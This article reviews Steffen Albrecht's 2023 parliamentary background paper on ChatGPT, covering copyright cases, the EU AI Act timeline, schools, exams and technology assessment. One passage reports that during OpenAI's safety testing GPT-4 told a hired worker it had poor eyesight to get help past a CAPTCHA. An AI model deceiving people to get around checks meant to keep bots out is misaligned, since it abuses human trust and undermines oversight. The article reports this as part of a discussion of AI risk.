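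German courts have since given partial answers. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a photographer's suit against LAION, a non-profit that had copied a picture while compiling a dataset for AI training. The court relied mainly on a separate exception for scientific research, and the higher court in Hamburg rejected the photographer's appeal in December 2025. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists. OpenAI's models had responded to simple prompts with the lyrics of well-known German songs, almost word for word. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this counts as copying, and that § 44b does not cover it.

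The two lines of reasoning are compatible, because copying works to analyse them can be lawful even if a model that retains them goes beyond analysis. Higher courts may disagree. But the Munich ruling makes Albrecht's point about personal data more pressing, because a company cannot be sure it is obeying copyright or data protection law if it cannot check what its model has memorised.

The chapter's social concern is the people who label data. Besides OpenAI's workers in Kenya, Albrecht mentions the older case of ImageNet, the picture collection behind major advances in image recognition, which depended on people who did small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. This work usually offers low pay and no prospect of training or promotion. The AI Act does nothing about these conditions, since it regulates AI systems and leaves their makers' labour practices to other laws.

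### What the final chapter asked of lawmakers

In chapter 7, Albrecht writes that language models affect the foundations of how people process knowledge and live together. It therefore appears appropriate for the state to set the conditions for developing and using them. Three things seem especially urgent:

- more transparency about data and the behaviour of models
- ways to label or recognise AI output
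- effective protection of users' data

These are Albrecht's own judgements, though cautiously worded. The rest of the chapter consists mostly of questions, such as whether there were acute gaps in the law before the AI Act applied, whether measures under existing laws could close them, and whether "soft law" (rules without legal force) could work in the short term. Albrecht suggests that developers could be urged to discuss their work with other disciplines and the public, that the state could fund research on bias and meaningful tests, and that public authorities might need their own guidelines.

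Regulators and courts have been able to act under existing law. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT three weeks before the paper appeared, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages properly. The Munich judgment also applied ordinary copyright law. But such interventions come case by case, and usually after the product is on the market.

The background paper barely covers the risk of people losing control of AI systems. One footnote mentions that OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could use the internet to copy itself, manipulating people into helping it past the puzzles that keep bots off websites. Albrecht presents this as an example of safety work and leaves out the result. OpenAI reported that the model failed to copy itself, but that it told a hired worker it had poor eyesight to explain why it needed help with a puzzle.

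In a second footnote, Albrecht lists the March 2023 open letter on pausing AI development alongside several other appeals. He cites two critics but doesn't give either side's argument. In the main text, he describes all these appeals as calls for more intensive reflection. That understates the letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

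The omission can be defended, since the research committee had asked about a chatbot and about education, and the letter appeared after the cut-off date. In 2024, ÖAW still judged that research was far from producing machines hostile to humans. But a system can escape control without being hostile or conscious, and the GPT-4 test did not depend on either trait. European lawmakers took the possible loss of control more seriously. The preamble to the AI Act lists models that copy themselves, and the difficulty of keeping models in line with human intentions, among the risks that the largest developers have to consider.

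### The AI Act and its dates

In 2021 the European Commission proposed sorting AI systems by the risk of their use, which fits Albrecht's principle. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, in a timeline updated in October 2026, that Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. At the hearing of May 2023, Hacker had wanted only minimum standards for the models, with most of the rules applied to their use. Andrulis argued that a developer cannot foresee or control what customers do with a model. But only the developer can disclose what went into the model, so Albrecht's first demand, transparency about data, requires rules for models as well.

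The final Act contains both. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

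The Act also addresses Albrecht's second demand by requiring providers to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and to mark artificial text, images and sound in machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exemption relies on human review, which proved laborious in Bavaria and which automation bias undermines.

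The strictest rules concern high-risk uses, which include AI that decides on admission to schools and universities or assesses students. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new date for education is 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas).

| Date | What begins to apply |
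|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission; labelling duties, with some extra months for marking by existing systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for separate systems in fields such as education, employment and migration |
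| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into products such as lifts or toys |

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) finds the reform more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Someone who thinks the demands are right can object to the delay itself, because schools and job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection. Albrecht asked about the period before the Act applies with a short transition in mind. In education, that period will have lasted more than four and a half years from the publication of his report.

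Germany has been slow as well, missing the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities. The cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which already oversees telecommunications and energy networks. The agency may have limited influence over chatbots, because the Omnibus also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, as Orrick notes.

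## Schools, universities and research, and Albrecht's later commentary

Albrecht found it astonishing that schools and universities debated ChatGPT more intensely than most institutions, given that the chatbot was well known to be unreliable and the draft AI Act already treated education as a high-risk field. In one test, two identical requests for literature on inflation produced quite different lists, and at least one of the recommended works did not exist. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned against relying on ChatGPT for anything important.

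ChatGPT passed standardised tests in medicine, law and computer science but failed the Bavarian Abitur, the exam that qualifies pupils for university. A bachelor's thesis written almost entirely by the chatbot also failed because of "serious defects".

### Pupils and students

The fifth chapter quotes pupils who used ChatGPT in different ways. One kept asking for a more detailed explanation until the material made sense. Another gave it the tedious work to have more time for thinking, and a third copied its answers to English homework. Albrecht adds that ChatGPT can suggest outlines, set practice questions and supply model answers. It can serve as a personal tutor for learners who know how to phrase their requests.

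Learners may hand over so much work to language models that they never learn to write well or to find and judge information. Albrecht also reports the concern that people who learn mainly with a machine miss out on social learning, which prepares them to take part in society.

Albrecht doubts that many learners will avoid the work in this way. Motivating people to acquire skills is part of teaching, and teachers can do it through suitable exams, group learning or a sense of achievement. They can also supervise practice in class. Besides, he writes, learners are usually motivated and see why each step is necessary.

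In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of optimism with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and a control group with only books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and those with the hints 127 percent higher. In an exam without any help, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had received hints did about as well as the control group.

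The pupils who did worse did not notice they were learning less. This weakens Albrecht's point about motivation, since a motivated pupil who believes the chatbot is helping has no reason to stop using it. His point about teaching is better supported, because the chatbot version that did no harm included hints that teachers had helped write.

### Teachers and marking

Teachers can have ChatGPT draft lesson plans, exercises and quizzes, but they have to check the results because the system is not adapted to their curriculum. Albrecht is particularly interested in the chatbot's ability to produce the same material at several levels of difficulty, which normally takes a lot of work. It can also rewrite texts in plain language for pupils with disabilities. The German Ethics Council said such systems can support inclusion but cautioned that they are not a general solution.

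Albrecht reports that automated essay marking was not yet considered possible. Exam regulations usually require a human examiner anyway. Albrecht adds in the sixth chapter that copyright protects exam answers. Teachers may not paste them into ChatGPT, because OpenAI reserves the right to use whatever people enter. He therefore thought it far-fetched that pupils would hand in machine-written texts for another machine to mark.

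This soon became less far-fetched when Fobizz, a German company that the background paper mentions as a way to use OpenAI's models without a personal account, began offering schools an AI grading assistant. Rainer Mühlhoff and Marte Henningsen tested the assistant in *Chatbots im Schulunterricht* (2024). It gave the same text different marks on different attempts, often missed nonsense, and gave top scores only to texts written by ChatGPT. These results supported Albrecht's view that the technology was not ready, even though it was already on the market.

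### Why exams had to change

In most subjects, examiners judge students' knowledge and reasoning by their writing, because they cannot observe either directly. A good essay is evidence of thought only if the student had to think to write it. With ChatGPT, students can produce a good essay without that thinking. This problem is most serious at universities, where teachers know their students less well than at school.

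One answer would be to identify machine-written texts. Plagiarism software looks for passages that match existing sources, but a chatbot composes a new text each time. Special detectors had not proved effective by early 2023. Bavaria's centre of expertise for remote exams advised against them because nobody could verify how they worked and their results would not stand up legally. It also had data protection concerns.

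A ban on ChatGPT is hard to enforce without reliable proof that a student used it. Handwritten exams put some students at a disadvantage, and secure exam rooms or video supervision take a lot of effort. The remaining option is to change the exams themselves, and Albrecht lists three changes that were under discussion: allowing ChatGPT as an aid, having students document or explain how they worked, and adding an oral part.

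He also argues that simply handing an exam over to ChatGPT is a poor strategy, because students who cannot spot its errors risk a bad mark. This argument depended on how weak the chatbot was in early 2023. As models improve, students need to know less to hand in convincing work, so the case for new exams is stronger now than when Albrecht made it.

Four days after the paper appeared, an interviewer asked Albrecht whether AI texts would become detectable in the foreseeable future. "I highly doubt it," he replied in *What ChatGPT means for education and science*, published by Helmholtz, the research association to which KIT belongs. He saw more promise in watermarks, patterns in the text that machines can recognise but readers don't notice. Watermarks work only if the developers cooperate.

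In July 2023 OpenAI withdrew its detector because it was too inaccurate, which supported Albrecht's doubts about detecting AI-written text. But in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector made hardly any mistakes on medium-length and long passages. Albrecht's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about the technology. The legal problem remains, because a detector gives the examiner a probability, whereas plagiarism software can show the passage a student copied.

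German policy has moved in the direction the paper described. In October 2024 the education ministers of the federal states jointly recommended that schools take a constructive and critical approach to AI and develop their assessment methods further. Albrecht had already explained in the interview how assessment could change. Teachers would discuss the research question, the search for sources and the structure of the argument with students while they work, and would mark these steps too. This takes much more of a teacher's time than marking a finished essay, but Albrecht does not estimate the extra time in either the paper or the interview.

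### Who benefits

Albrecht reports the fear that ChatGPT would further widen the gap between strong and weak pupils, because strong pupils had often benefited more from earlier digital tools. Learners differ in the skills needed to use it well, and any fees would further disadvantage poorer families. However, a chatbot can also help children whose parents are unable to help them.

Albrecht writes that observations so far pointed towards greater inequality. He cites two sources, one of them the press report that also supplied the pupils' quotations. According to a footnote, those quotations are anecdotal, may lack context and reflect what the media find interesting. In the interview, Albrecht added only that teachers had told TAB similar things. This evidence justified looking into the effect on inequality but was far too little to establish it.

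ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Tutoren* (2025), a briefing for the Austrian parliament written with KIT's institute for technology assessment, still takes the hopeful view that AI tutors can make learning fairer by giving targeted help to pupils from poor or less educated families. It lists teaching concepts, working infrastructure and data protection as conditions for this. Schools in poor areas often lack these, so their pupils may benefit least, even though they need the help most.

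### Data protection and administration

OpenAI required parental consent for users under 18. Because it was largely unclear what the company did with users' data, German schools and universities could not ask even adults to use ChatGPT in a way that involved entering personal details. They found two ways around the problem:

- Classes used a teacher's account or invented user details, and took care not to type in anything personal.
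- The institution or an outside provider set up accounts, processed the data lawfully and passed none of it on to OpenAI.

The law on both was still unsettled. The first could only be a stopgap, because it depends on every pupil being careful in every conversation. The second has become policy. The federal states have commissioned a school chatbot, telli, which pupils can use without an account at an AI company. Telli also partly meets the demand, which Albrecht had reported, that access should not depend on money.

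Universities could also use chatbots to advise students or write course descriptions. As a warning, Albrecht cites a US college that used ChatGPT to help write a message responding to a mass shooting, and later apologised. The message caused offence because people expected a person to have written it, although nobody had complained of factual errors.

### Research

After the first papers named ChatGPT as an author, the journals *Nature* and *Science* prohibited the practice, since only people can take responsibility for results. Researchers may still use such systems if they disclose it. Albrecht expects the systems to help most with standard sections of papers and grant applications, such as descriptions of methods. Researchers who struggle with English could also publish more easily in international journals.

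More fundamentally, a language model loses the connection between an idea and its source during training. Scholars cite sources to give credit and to show where an idea comes from and which school of thought it belongs to. When a chatbot offers an idea without its source, the researcher has to reconstruct all this. Systems that search the literature while answering can now supply references, but a reference found afterwards may not be the idea's actual source.

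Albrecht also describes how pressure to publish could reinforce itself. Researchers use chatbots to write faster, so the number of papers grows. Everyone then has more to read and more competition, until even reluctant researchers need the same tools. Some observers hoped that the increase in papers would at least expose the problem and lead to reform. The mechanism is plausible and does not depend on cheating. Requiring researchers to disclose their use of AI would not stop it.

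### The interview and the talks of 2023

In the Helmholtz interview, published on 25 April 2023, a day before the hearing, Albrecht took positions he had left out of the paper. He had not signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which he considered "a bit too unworldly". He said that lawmakers could not agree on rules within six months and that the letter gave the impression that existing systems were harmless. He was also surprised that so many developers had signed, when they could have stopped undesirable developments in their own companies. But he welcomed the public debate the letter had started.

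Albrecht was right about the pace of politics, since the AI Act did not come into force until August 2024. His criticism is less fair to the letter, which asked for a pause of *at least* six months and wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules. Developers also had good reason to sign a call for a joint pause, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors.

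He also rejected general bans on ChatGPT as too sweeping, and described how some university teachers used it to generate counter-arguments for students to answer. He saw less use for it in the natural sciences because it was weak in logic and mathematics, but that reservation is now outdated.

TAB's *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education* lists three talks that Albrecht gave later that year, in Vienna, Darmstadt and Munich. In the subtitle of the Darmstadt talk, Albrecht describes it as a view of ChatGPT and scholarly texts from technology assessment "und eigener Betroffenheit" (and from being personally affected). The 2024 essay, published in a conference volume on the same subject, very probably grew out of this talk.

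### What text generators do to technology assessment

Albrecht's background paper examined how chatbots affect other people's work. The third section of his essay discusses their effect on his own profession, technology assessment. That work consists largely of collecting texts, evaluating them and rewriting them for a particular audience, and a text generator can attempt all three tasks.

Albrecht sees possible gains in using the systems to search large amounts of research and press coverage, include more languages than a human team can read, and point to overlooked perspectives. He also suggests that a chatbot could draft the summary or the overview of current law in reports for politicians, since these tend to follow a fixed pattern and have to be ready quickly. Some researchers were discussing reports that adapt automatically to each reader's interests.

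He also cautions that weighing evidence or political options takes judgement that draws on experience and values. Early experiments produced texts too predictable to be of much use as policy advice, and summaries could leave out important points. Checking everything is laborious, and confidential data must stay out of any system that does not protect them.

Undetected errors could gradually make scientific texts worse and reduce public trust in them. Researchers found a left-liberal slant in ChatGPT's answers, which conflicts with an assessment office's duty to be impartial. Because the systems rely on past patterns, they could also hide new views in society.

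The last two objections are especially serious for TAB, whose reports need the approval of every parliamentary group. Rapporteurs from opposing parties will spot a slanted sentence, but they can't object to the omission of a study that the software never found. Albrecht concludes that using text generators outside experiments appears questionable for now.

The essay is nevertheless more open to the technology than the paper. Albrecht finds it interesting and desirable to test how researchers and text generators can work together, and he welcomes technical help in principle. He explains this attitude with two norms from the sociologist Robert Merton: science should be open to contributions from any source, and it should systematically question all of them. Such questioning is badly needed with chatbots, because they rarely express doubt about their own statements.

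In April 2023, Albrecht was writing amid hype about the technology. By the autumn, he thought specialised debates had replaced the hype and the technology had developed within the limits of the earlier systems.

TAB has since moved beyond this caution. Albrecht was one of six researchers from Karlsruhe, Vienna and Berlin who wrote *Generative AI in policy-oriented technology assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 TAB (2025) issued guidelines for its own use of generative AI at every stage of a study, from conception to the communication of results, which implies that it expects its staff to use the tools.

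Two posts on TAB's blog accompanied the change. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) recalled that astonishment at ChatGPT quickly gave way to uncertainty, and asked what the technology means for an office that advises parliament. Three months later, Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) described the office's current experiments. The office is still testing the technology, but now alongside regular rules.

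### Reception and the larger education project

The background paper was TAB's most popular publication of 2023. According to TAB's annual report, readers downloaded it 8,862 times from KIT's repository. A study of power blackouts came second with 5,020 downloads. The figure for the background paper doesn't include copies from other libraries or the Bundestag's website.

Press coverage began before the study was published. *Die Zeit* reported on 10 February 2023 that it had been commissioned, and the education news service Table.Media called it a "Blitz-Gutachten", or lightning report. When the study came out, the *Merkur* website repeated its phrase about developments nobody could yet foresee. Parliament's newspaper and youth portal also covered the subject.

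Abroad, the paper circulated mainly among specialists. EPTA, the network of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices, lists it in its shared database as *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing*, with an English summary. EPTA's October 2023 conference in Barcelona was about generative AI, and Albrecht sat on the education panel. Any direct influence on a ministry or on another parliament's decisions is harder to trace.

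Academic citations are not always good evidence of influence. Tekin's *ChatGPT im Unterricht Deutsch als Fremdsprache* (2023), a Turkish article on teaching German as a foreign language, cites more than thirty pages of Albrecht's report in a single citation to support a list of fields where people can use ChatGPT. The article's own suggestions for the classroom come from trying out prompts.

The study's clearest effect was on TAB itself, where its success encouraged the office to introduce TA-Kompakt, a short format for urgent topics. The next study of this kind, on nuclear fusion, began in December 2023.

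The larger project on AI in education has taken much longer. In May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, TAB was already seeking outside experts through the call *Anwendungspotenziale und Herausforderungen von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bildung* (2021). It commissioned two expert reports, one on international research and one on Germany, and later had to update them. Albrecht's visible contributions to the project are the ChatGPT study and the talks. TAB planned to submit the final report to the parliamentary rapporteurs in the third quarter of 2025, but the project page does not list it among the publications.

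Meanwhile, the Bundestag's own research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, compiled recent studies for members of parliament in *Zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz im Bildungsbereich* (2026). TAB's project differs in concentrating on vocational training, which Albrecht had found under-represented in the 2023 debate. That gap matters more now that four out of five apprentices in Berlin use AI, according to *KI in der Bildung* (2026), a policy paper from the city's chamber of commerce (IHK).
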